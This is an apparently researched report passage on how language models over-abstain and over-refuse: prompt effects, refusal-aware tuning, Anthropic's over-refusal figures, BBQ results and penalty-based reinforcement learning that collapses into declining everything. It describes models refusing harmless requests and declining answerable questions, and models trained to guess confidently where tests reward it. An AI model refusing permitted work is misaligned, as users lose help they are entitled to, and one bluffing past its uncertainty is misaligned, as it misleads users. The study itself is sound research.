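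Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step had an even larger effect on these music questions than threatening it. With the neutral prompt, reasoning raised declines of answerable questions from 7.8% to 39.9%, while right answers fell from 48.0% to 40.2%. The model lost about 24 right answers for every 100 extra declines, close to the number it would have got right by blind guessing. Reasoning may have helped the model identify questions on which it would only have been guessing. It may also have helped with some of the questions the model still answered, in which case the declines replaced more right answers than these totals suggest.

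### Threats with images and documents

More recent models rarely abstain unless the prompt raises the possibility. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL 2,079 questions about images and documents. They made almost half of the questions unanswerable, for example by hiding part of an image, removing a page or adding a contradictory caption. They used two prompts. The standard one didn't mention abstaining, while the other added a threat about prison and fines and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure.

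Each cell below gives the result with the standard prompt, then with the threat. The figures for declined answerable questions are approximations calculated from the published rates.

| Model and questions | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 67.3% → 64.6% | 2% → 9% | 83.0% → 28.8% |
| GPT-5, documents | 62.9% → 61.2% | 1% → 7% | 98.0% → 46.5% |
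| Qwen 2.5, documents | 58.2% → 59.8% | 1% → 7% | 96.4% → 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, science images | 60.7% → 59.7% | 0% → 5% | 98.8% → 58.3% |
| GPT-5, science images | 68.3% → 61.8% | 1% → 11% | 95.1% → 62.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, science images | 50.0% → 47.3% | 1% → 2% | 96.0% → 81.8% |

When told it could decline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped answering more than half of the unanswerable questions about documents, and lost fewer than three right answers for every 100 answerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models can often detect, to some extent, when the evidence is inadequate, but that this ability is suppressed under ordinary prompts.

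This is less convincing for GPT-5 on science images. The threat led it to decline about 29 more of the 300 answerable questions, and it got about 20 fewer right, which is roughly the loss expected if it had declined questions at random. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that GPT-5 could identify which answerable questions it was likely to get wrong.

How well a model recognised an unanswerable question also depended on what was wrong with the question. When the prompt included the threat and asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86.4% of document questions whose evidence was missing, but only 37.6% of those whose evidence was contradictory. Permission to decline evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't notice the problem.

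Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried a separate checker, as in *CURA*, but got very different results. One copy of the model answered the question, and a second copy either approved the answer or replaced it with "I Don't Know". With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and no threat in the prompt, the pair answered only 14.8% of the unanswerable document questions, while the model alone answered 83.0%. But the pair also declined about 42% of the answerable ones, and the share of correct answers fell from 67.3% to 46.2%.

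The drop in correct answers to answerable questions is partly explained by the checker's instructions, which told it to look actively for flaws and to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining. It couldn't send an answer back for correction, so if it found a mistake or weak reasoning, it had to abstain even when the evidence was sufficient. A version that allowed up to three rounds of revision did no better, answering 46.1% of answerable questions correctly. The check in *CURA* judged only whether a task was feasible, not whether an answer was good enough.

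## How refusal training produces declines of answerable questions

Madhusudhan and colleagues' cautious prompt led Mistral 7B to decline most of the answerable exam questions but hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral had less knowledge, but differences in training may also have contributed to this gap, because developers deliberately train models to decline.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, using example refusals and reinforcement learning that rewards such refusals. It can also make the model over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Refusal-aware tuning, despite its name, teaches abstention. It trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it is likely to get wrong, and can lead it to say the same to questions it could answer. This is over-abstention, though some researchers also call it "over-refusal".

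### Relabelling a model's mistakes

In refusal-aware tuning, researchers first test the model on questions whose answers they know. They then train it on the same questions to give the correct answer where it was right and to say "I don't know" where it was wrong.

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early form of the method, tried on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. One version used refusals to replace the answers to questions the model had missed, which wastes information because the model is never trained on the right answers to those questions. The main version kept every correct answer and added a statement of the model's confidence, so the model learned to answer and express doubt at the same time.

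It can also make the model lose many answers it used to get right. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which relabelling cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On each set, the model lost more than a third of its right answers. These figures don't show how many of those answers became "I don't know" rather than mistakes, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary declines, which they trace to two kinds of conflict in the training examples.

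### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model can correctly give the birth year of one minor composer but not of another. After relabelling, the training answer is a year for the first question and "I don't know" for the second. The questions differ only in the name, so the model's internal representations of them may be almost identical, which would make it hard for the model to learn when to answer.

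This can make a model decline even when most of the labels are real answers. Suppose the model can't tell 100 such questions apart, and 40 of them are labelled "I don't know". Training pushes the model toward giving that reply with a probability of about 40% on all 100. The remaining 60% is split among birth years, because each year fits only a few of the questions, while "I don't know" fits them all. If the model used to give the right year a probability of 60%, that year now gets 60% of 60%, or 36%. A model that gives its most probable reply would have got the year right before, but will now say "I don't know".

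Zhu and colleagues looked for these conflicts in several models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each question relabelled "I don't know", they searched for a question that had kept its answer and had a very similar representation (a similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical). They found substantial numbers of these pairs across models and question sets. This doesn't prove that the models couldn't distinguish the paired questions, because the small remaining difference in representation might reflect the model's confidence.

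Some questions may be wrongly labeled as unknown before training begins. For multiple-choice questions, Zhu and colleagues measure knowledge by the probability the model gives to the right option, and they count a question as unknown if that probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a question would count as unknown if the model gave 45% to the right option and less to each of the others. The model would have answered that question correctly, so training on the label would directly teach it to over-abstain.

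### Labels that go out of date

During training, a model may become able to answer a question that it missed at first, but the training example still has "I don't know" as the answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much training changes a model by training Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, so the training should have added little new knowledge. They then retested it on MMLU, a large set of academic questions. The probability of the right answer rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%.

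The share of labels that went out of date is probably much smaller. A rise from 10% to 12% counts as an improvement, although the model would still get the question wrong. The questions were also picked for their low starting probabilities, which have more room to rise than to fall, so many would have improved even if training had moved them at random.

Zhu and colleagues think that training of this kind mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. If so, the model had stored the answers to some of the questions labelled "I don't know" but couldn't yet produce them. Training on that label then teaches the model to decline questions it could have answered after a little practice.

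### One response for "unanswerable" and "too hard for me"

Questions that have no answer differ from questions whose answer the model doesn't know. On collections of unanswerable questions, the model declined at an extremely high rate after the version of *R-Tuning* that replaced answers, and at a low rate after ordinary tuning. The model's replies included "I do not know the answer" and "It is impossible to know".

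Declining is the right response to an unanswerable question, but "I do not know the answer" and "It is impossible to know" make different claims. If a question has an answer that the model does not know, only the first reply is true, and the second may stop the user from looking further. A model that has learned to treat the phrases as interchangeable could also become more likely to decline hard questions after seeing examples of unanswerable ones.

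This kind of training could also be why the models in the logic experiment described puzzles as unanswerable after declining them, though the wording of the prompt is enough to explain that.

### Removing the conflicting examples

Zhu and colleagues' fix, called CRaFT, leaves out the examples most likely to conflict. It measures the model's certainty as well as its accuracy. For open-ended questions, it measures certainty by asking the same question ten times and checking how similar the answers are. CRaFT then keeps the correctly answered questions on which the model is most certain, and relabels only the incorrectly answered ones on which it is least certain.

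CRaFT also drops missed questions if the model's accuracy on them rose during the practice round of training, since their labels would soon be out of date. The researchers then train the original model on the remaining questions.

Selecting by certainty substantially reduced the number of very similar questions with opposite labels, and Zhu and colleagues report that the whole method reduced unnecessary declines and improved overall performance. It probably works partly because a model has a signal of its own uncertainty before it answers, but no direct signal that its answer is wrong. However, CRaFT tends to leave out questions that the model answers wrongly with high certainty, so the model gets few examples of declining them. Those wrong answers are the mistakes a user would most want it to avoid.

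### Harmless requests that look harmful

Some harmless requests resemble the ones that safety training teaches models to refuse. A question about how to kill a computer process shares a verb with a request for help killing someone, but a model should refuse only the second. Early tests of over-refusal, XSTest in 2023 and the larger OR-Bench in 2024, collected harmless requests that look harmful, and some models of the time refused many of them.

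Over-refusal is now rare in at least one developer's own tests. For the 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages, as well as harmful requests from the same areas. Each cell below gives the result first without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and then with the one used on Anthropic's website, Claude.ai.

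| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% → 0.34% | 94.67% → 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% → 0.47% | 96.34% → 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% → 1.54% | 96.67% → 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% → 0.59% | 96.94% → 99.54% |

With the Claude.ai prompt, which contains safety instructions, all four models handled more harmful requests safely but also refused more harmless ones. Instructions can therefore cause some over-refusal without any change in training. But a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and was still slightly less safe on harmful ones, evidently because it was worse at telling the two apart.

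Coding tasks showed more of a trade-off. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones that touched on security, ten times each. Opus 5 helped with 99.7% of the permitted requests but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones, while Sonnet 5 helped with 96.9% and refused 90.7%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests of this kind much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the reverse pattern for that model, which helped with the most permitted tasks and refused the fewest malicious ones among the models compared. Still, Claude Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with 99.0% of the permitted ones.

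Low average rates can hide subjects on which models refuse more often. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 refused 5.1% of a set of political prompts, and its successor Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1%. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a 2025 commentary, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, and the refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The model may have been reacting to alarming words or being more careful where a mistake would do most harm. Anthropic's main test also uses clearly harmless requests, so it leaves out the borderline ones where over-refusal is most likely.

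Some of the refusals that users see come from separate classifiers that Anthropic runs to screen requests, rather than from the model's training. Counts of refusals in everyday use therefore include the classifiers' refusals as well as the model's, but Anthropic left the classifiers out of these tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

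### Choosing "unknown" on a bias test

On BBQ, a test of social bias, a model can avoid a sensitive question without openly refusing by choosing "unknown", which is one of the listed answers. One question describes two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown", and choosing the 78-year-old would suggest a stereotype about age. A longer version adds that the 78-year-old was eagerly greeting everyone, while the 22-year-old held back because they couldn't remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old.

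Anthropic reports these results for four of its models. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with different safeguards around it.

| Model | Right when the text doesn't give the answer | Right when it does | Bias score when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
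| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | +1.77% |

The models were almost always right when the correct answer was "unknown", but they missed 10 to 28% of the questions whose answers were in the text. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these mistakes were "unknown" and how many named the wrong person. Most were probably "unknown", at least for the three models that almost never named anyone without evidence, because it would be odd if they often named the wrong person when the evidence pointed to someone else.

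The bias score helps to show what triggers these mistakes, because a negative score means that the model chose "unknown" more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. In the test's original formula, the score is the number of answers that fit a stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the number of answers other than "unknown". If Anthropic used that formula, the two kinds of question were equally common, and all of Mythos 5.1's mistakes were "unknown" answers, the model declined about 10.9% of the questions whose answers confirmed a stereotype and 9.3% of those whose answers contradicted one.

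On those assumptions, avoiding stereotyped conclusions explains only a small part of the declines. Mythos 5.1 seems to have declined mostly because of the type of question, which involves two people from different groups, one of whom did something unflattering. Sonnet 5 made the most errors, and slightly more of them matched stereotypes than went against them.

Some of the mistakes may be defensible. The organisers had only just met the new members, and forgetting a few names at a first meeting is weak evidence that someone is forgetful, so a careful reader could reasonably choose "unknown" for the longer version too.

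The comparison between models is also uneven, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 without reasoning, while the Mythos models always reason. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 the same way, and the newer model scored nearly six points higher on questions with an answer in the text while remaining near-perfect on questions without one. So a model can get better at answering these questions and still avoid naming people when there is no evidence.

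None of these figures shows that safety training caused the declines. The earlier experiment is better evidence. In it, a model learned to reason about written safety principles and then apparently chose "unknown" for nearly everything. That training must have changed how the model responded to the answerable questions, because their answers were still in the text.

### A default that familiar names switch off

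In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic. They found a mechanism that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar people and things, and so helps determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know.

Declining appears to be the model's default unless features for a known name, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress it. A known name can also suppress the default when the model lacks the fact it needs, as the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy does in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where the model makes up an answer.

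Recognising a name isn't the same as knowing the answer, so a model should also be able to make the opposite mistake and decline a question it could answer. It might have learned one fact about an obscure person without seeing the name often enough to suppress its default of declining. It would then say that it doesn't know, although it might pick the right answer from a list with no option to decline. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and testing it would require facts that the model knows about people whose names it barely recognises.

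The researchers also found evidence that, during its later training, the model combines features for particular kinds of harm into a general feature for harmful requests. This could help to explain over-refusal. A novelist's harmless question about a poisoning might activate several of the narrower features, and through them the general one.

Later experiments fit parts of this account. As described earlier, abstaining and refusing shift activations in similar ways, which we would expect if different triggers lead to a partly shared response. Confidence strongly affected declines in Gemma 3 27B, so things other than familiar names can probably switch off a default. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and a mechanism found in selected examples may not account for most of its declines.

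### How a trained habit can look like saved work

Refusal-aware tuning and safety training can both make a model decline questions it could have answered, because it learns to respond to cues that went with declining in training, such as a sensitive subject. This can happen even if the training doesn't reward the model for saving work. In refusal-aware tuning, the labels depend on whether the model was right and, in CRaFT, also on how certain it was. In safety training, they depend on whether the request is harmful. How much this happens may depend on the model's size, as the effect of instruction tuning did in the Gemma 4 family. The closest human parallel may be the Mechanical Turk workers, if attention checks had trained them to follow instructions out of habit.

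A habit learned in training can nevertheless look like effort avoidance. Models tend to get long problems wrong more often than short ones, so relabelling wrong answers as "I don't know" gives that label to a larger share of the long problems. A model could then learn to decline problems because they are long, including some it would have solved. Comparing long and short problems that the model gets right equally often wouldn't rule this out, because the habit would still make it decline the long ones more often. A better test would train two copies of the model, one on the ordinary labels and one on a set in which long and short problems are equally likely to be labelled "I don't know".

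## What happens when wrong answers cost more than abstaining

Refusal-aware tuning teaches a model to decline questions it gets wrong, but it takes no account of how much a wrong answer would matter. A scoring rule can. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A respondent whose chance of being right is p can expect to earn

p − λ(1 − p)

by answering. That beats the 0 points for abstaining only if

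p > λ / (1 + λ).

The break-even chance is 50% when λ is 1 and 10/11, or about 91%, when λ is 10. When λ is 0, as in most tests of language models, answering is better than abstaining if there is any chance of being right.

A model that follows this rule will decline many questions it could have answered. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and can't tell which ones it will miss. With λ at 1, answering them all earns 60 points on average (80 minus 20). With λ at 10, answering them all loses 120 points on average (80 minus 200), so the model should decline all 100, even though it would get about 80 right if it had to answer. Those 80 or so declines are over-abstention, but declining every question is still the best policy under that penalty. Over-abstention under a penalty is a mistake only when the model's chance of being right is above break-even.

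### Exams that deduct marks

Until 2016 the SAT, a US college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. λ was therefore 0.25 and the break-even chance 20%, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right. In general, deducting 1/(n − 1) points on a question with n options puts break-even at 1/n. Frary's advice to skip a question only when guessing among all the choices follows from this, because ruling out even one option raises the chance of being right above break-even.

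Candidates who are more cautious than that lose marks. Suppose two people know the same amount and can each narrow 12 questions down to three of the five options. If one answers them all and the other leaves them blank, the first gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4), or a sixth of a point, per question, and finishes 2 points ahead. As with "don't know" in political quizzes, women will lose marks this way if they leave more questions blank than men who know as much.

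An examiner could test whether candidates skip too many questions by making them answer the ones they left blank. With a deduction of this size, accuracy above chance on those questions would show that they had been too cautious. With λ at 10, accuracy would have to exceed 91% to show this. Sturgis and colleagues ran this kind of test on people who had nothing to lose by guessing. The Mechanical Turk workers are probably more like exam candidates, because they may fear losing income over mistakes.

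### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the scoring of most AI tests for models' confident mistakes. A pretrained model will produce some false statements because it can't tell them from true ones. Later training could teach it to admit doubt, but most tests give no credit for that. If a model knows nothing about 100 four-option questions, it will get about 25 right by guessing and none by abstaining. Because guessing scores higher, developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up teaching them to guess.

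Kalai and colleagues want to change how established tests are scored rather than add new tests for hallucination, because the established tests dominate the rankings. They suggest, for example, instructing the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and telling it the penalty for a mistake. Moon points out that the preprint gives this penalty as 2 points when it should be 3. With a penalty of 2, answering breaks even at 67% confidence.

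An experiment by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, supports the argument. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on real search queries using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Before training, the model declined 32.5% of the test questions, and afterwards it declined none. Right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. The model's score would improve greatly on an ordinary test that counts only right answers, but would fall from −21.5 to −26.0 points per 100 questions if each mistake lost a point.

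The training evidently improved the answers as well as removing the declines, so some of the 14 extra right answers may be to questions the model could not have answered before. The same training raised the share of questions that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from 38.7% to 56.3%, although that model had declined only 6% of them.

Ordinary scoring could still discourage abstention even though models chose "Unknown" on one-third of Ling and colleagues' logic puzzles. The models could have treated "Unknown" as a third answer rather than a way to abstain, and a model that had learned to guess would have no reason to avoid it.

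### Telling a model about the penalty

Changing how a test is scored won't help much if the new rule doesn't change how models answer. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and "I don't know" would score 0, and asked them to maximise their expected score. A fifth version mentioned no penalty.

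No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions under any version, across about 70,000 replies. Between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. With a penalty (λ) of 100, a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question on average. Mohamadi and colleagues say that every model scored below zero from a penalty of 5 upward, but this can't be right for the best model, which would still average +0.64 at that penalty.

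Abstentions were also very rare on the maths problems. The penalty had some effect on the science questions, which were harder. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them when the prompt mentioned no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. So at least two of the models could respond to a penalty, but they did so far too weakly. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right, and no model got more than about three-quarters of these questions right.

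A model may answer despite the penalty because it ignores the penalty or because it is wrongly certain of its answer. A wrongly certain model should answer at any penalty, so the two cases look the same from outside. Mohamadi and colleagues give an example in which the model did express doubt. In the problem, Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah. He earned $40,000 four years ago and now earns 40% more than he did then. The task is to find their combined salary now, if both salaries rose together. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", and then answered 99,076.92, which was marked wrong.

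The answer in this example seems to be right and the answer key is probably mistaken, so the example is less damning than it looks. Lylah earned 40,000/1.3, or $30,769. If both salaries rose by 40%, the total is 1.4 × 70,769, or about $99,077. Faulty keys matter a great deal when penalties are heavy. At λ = 100, even a model that never makes a mistake loses points on average by answering if more than one key in 100 is wrong and it can't tell which.

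Neither of the newer experiments shows how today's leading models would respond to a plain numerical penalty. The threat of prison that made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decline more questions came with an instruction to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. The models that hardly reacted to the numbers in Moon's scoring rules were small.

A prompt's wording can affect how often a model declines more than the confidence threshold it states. Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which they raised in steps from 0 to 100%. With the prompt they used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. They then had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times, and with 13 of the paraphrases Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%. Because the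 main experiment used the paraphrase that produced the most declines, it shows that Gemma can follow such a rule but doesn't establish that it usually will.

### Putting the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into reinforcement learning. They trained six copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles in which each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. They used a different λ for each copy (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20).

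The unpenalised copy got about 84% of the puzzles right and almost never declined. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. These copies declined 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. The copy trained with λ = 20 declined every puzzle.

As the penalty for wrong answers rose, so did the penalty for replies that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), which lost λ/2 points. At the start of training, about 90% of replies to hard puzzles exceeded the token limit. The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if a puzzle seemed too complex or if it couldn't finish within the limit. The model may therefore have declined some hard puzzles to avoid an overlong reply rather than a wrong answer.

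Length was less of a problem in a second experiment, which used the larger Qwen3.5-4B and difficult competition maths. The table gives the results on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last column shows how the unpenalised copy did on the problems that each penalised copy declined.

| λ in training | Break-even | Right | Declined | Wrong | Unpenalised copy's accuracy on the declined problems |
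|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. When the penalty rose from 5 to 10, the model gave up 19 right answers per 100 problems to avoid about 2.5 wrong ones. That is a net gain of roughly 6 points per 100 problems if each mistake deducts 10 points, but a net loss of roughly 6 if each deducts only 5.

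These models learned a penalty during training. Getting one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a random λ between 0 and 10 printed in each prompt. Its decline rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the printed penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. It behaved much like a model trained with a constant λ of 3.6, the average. If a model ignores the printed number, its best policy is the one that suits the average penalty, and the model seems to have learned that simpler policy first.

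A penalised model's caution depends far more on the penalty for wrong answers used in training than on the one it faces afterwards, as one would expect of a trained habit.

### Which of these declines were mistakes?

For the last column of the table, Mohamadi and colleagues selected the problems that a penalised copy had declined in at least half of its attempts. The λ = 1 copy declined 154 problems this often. The unpenalised copy got 33.6% of them right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems, so the declined problems were clearly harder for it. It still answered the equivalent of about 52 of them correctly. That is at least close to over-abstention, though the right answers came from a sister model rather than the copy that declined.

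The unpenalised copy got 75.2% of the 878 problems that the λ = 10 copy declined right, so about 660 of those declines were over-abstention. But declining the 878 as a group was the right choice, because 75.2% is below the break-even chance of 91% and answering them all would have lost about 1.7 points per problem. Answering the other 1,660 as a group was also right, since the same figures imply that the unpenalised copy got about 95.5% of them right, which is above break-even.

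The published averages don't show whether some of these abstentions were mistakes. If the unpenalised copy solves each of the 878 problems three times in four, declining them all is correct. If it always solves 660 of them and never solves the rest, a model that could tell the two groups apart should have answered the 660.

The penalised copies declined some individual island puzzles that the unpenalised copy usually solved. The λ = 10 copy always declined one puzzle that the unpenalised copy solved in 87.5% of attempts. This was over-abstention, but it was the correct policy because 87.5% is below the 91% accuracy needed to justify answering under that penalty. The λ = 10 copy also declined another puzzle in 71.9% of attempts, although the unpenalised copy solved it every time, which looks like a mistake even under so harsh a penalty. The λ = 1 copy made a similar mistake when it declined,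 in 53.1% of attempts, a puzzle that the unpenalised copy solved 84.4% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues chose these puzzles to illustrate excess caution, so they don't show how common it is.

Declines were less well targeted on medical exam questions, which mostly test recall. A copy of Qwen3-1.7B trained with λ at 1 declined 2,020 of 4,183 four-option questions. The unpenalised copy got 37.6% of the declined questions right and 50.1% of the whole set. Corrected for guessing, those figures fall to about 17% and about a third. Declining was still the right choice on average, because 37.6% is below the 50% accuracy above which answering scores better than declining.

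When λ was 10, the medical model declined 99.6% of the questions, which was close to the best policy available. Answering breaks even at 91% accuracy, and none of the medical models got more than 87% right even on the questions it chose to answer. The similar breakdown on the island puzzles at λ = 20 was a failure of training, because the same model could carry out a better policy. The copy trained with λ at 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while declining everything earns 0.

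### How training collapses into abstention

Gao and colleagues trace this kind of failure to GRPO, a popular method of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model respond to the same question several times (eight, in their experiments) and compares the rewards within the group. Training then reinforces each response in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

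Suppose a model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question, each with a reward of −1, and abstains once, with a reward of 0. The mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention has an advantage of +2.6 and each wrong answer has one of −0.4. Now suppose the reward for abstaining is −0.99 instead of 0. The gap between the two rewards and the standard deviation both shrink to a hundredth of their former size, so the abstention's advantage is still +2.6. Making abstention only slightly better than a wrong answer therefore doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining in such a group.

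Reinforcing abstention on that question is reasonable, since the model has just failed it seven times. But "I don't know" is a possible reply to every question, so making it more likely on one may make it more likely on others. *Honesty Is a Race* measured a similar spillover in a model that judged whether a statement follows from given facts. Before reinforcement learning, training on problems of one kind shifted the model's verdict on the other kind about as much as on the same kind.

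Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that could teach a model when to abstain. When they trained on 64 questions at a time, the model soon abstained on everything. Once that happens, every response in a group earns the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model has nothing left to learn from.

Dividing by the standard deviation can't be the whole explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues and *Honesty Is a Race* both used a version of GRPO without that step, and models in both studies still collapsed. *Honesty Is a Race* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths problems. The model initially got 70.1% of its attempted answers right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

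With penalties below that value, the model declined at most 3% of new problems. At four times that value, it declined at least 99%. At a penalty of about 2.9, answering beats abstaining only when accuracy is above 75%. The model should therefore have gained by abstaining at first, yet after training it still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy had risen past 75% within 40 steps of training, before abstaining could become its usual response. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77 to 80%, below the 90% it needed, and the model almost entirely stopped answering.

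The title refers to this race between improving and giving up. The learned policy can also be crude. When the penalty was low, these models mostly kept answering problems they were likely to get wrong, and when it was high, they abandoned problems they had always solved. A perfect policy would weigh each problem separately, but their decisions depended more on their average accuracy than on their chance of solving the particular problem. Qwen3.5-4B's declines on competition maths were much better targeted, perhaps because it is a larger model that started from higher accuracy.

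Once answers have become rare, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer has an advantage of +2.6 if it's right and −2.6 if it's wrong, whatever λ is. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that the penalty has in effect become 1. If the designer had chosen a λ of 10, this would pull the model back toward answering, but with a mild penalty it would make the model more cautious than intended. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, and the same paper finds that collapse can disable that safeguard too.

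### The same collapse from different causes

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a mistake at 1 point and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table shows results for two small models after training on four-option medical questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: declined | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: declined |
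|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

IBM's Granite 2B went from declining almost nothing to declining everything. This was reasonable, because declining every question earns 0.30 points per question, while the Granite model in the row above, which still answered about a fifth of the questions, would have earned about 0.32. Qwen could answer more questions correctly, so it would have given up more points by declining. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

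Abstaining is harder to justify in the maths results. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained one version of Granite to say "I don't know" to problems it had missed, as in refusal-aware tuning. With the reward for abstaining set at 0, this version declined 96.1% of problems and got 1.9% right, for a score of about zero. Another version, without this earlier training and with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, got 66% right and 34% wrong, which would have scored 0.32 points per problem under the first version's scoring. The earlier training had apparently left the first version with too few attempts to learn from.

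Models can also abstain too little. The version of Granite that got 66% right never declined a maths problem, although the scoring allowed it. Granite had hardly ever abstained on maths beforehand, so the training had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

### Rewards that adapt to the model

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by making the reward depend on whether the model can currently solve the question. If any of the eight responses is right, abstentions earn −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions earn +1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain.

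The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the search queries, with scores in points per 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −71.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −31.1 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 11.9 |
| Adaptive reward | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | 9.3 |

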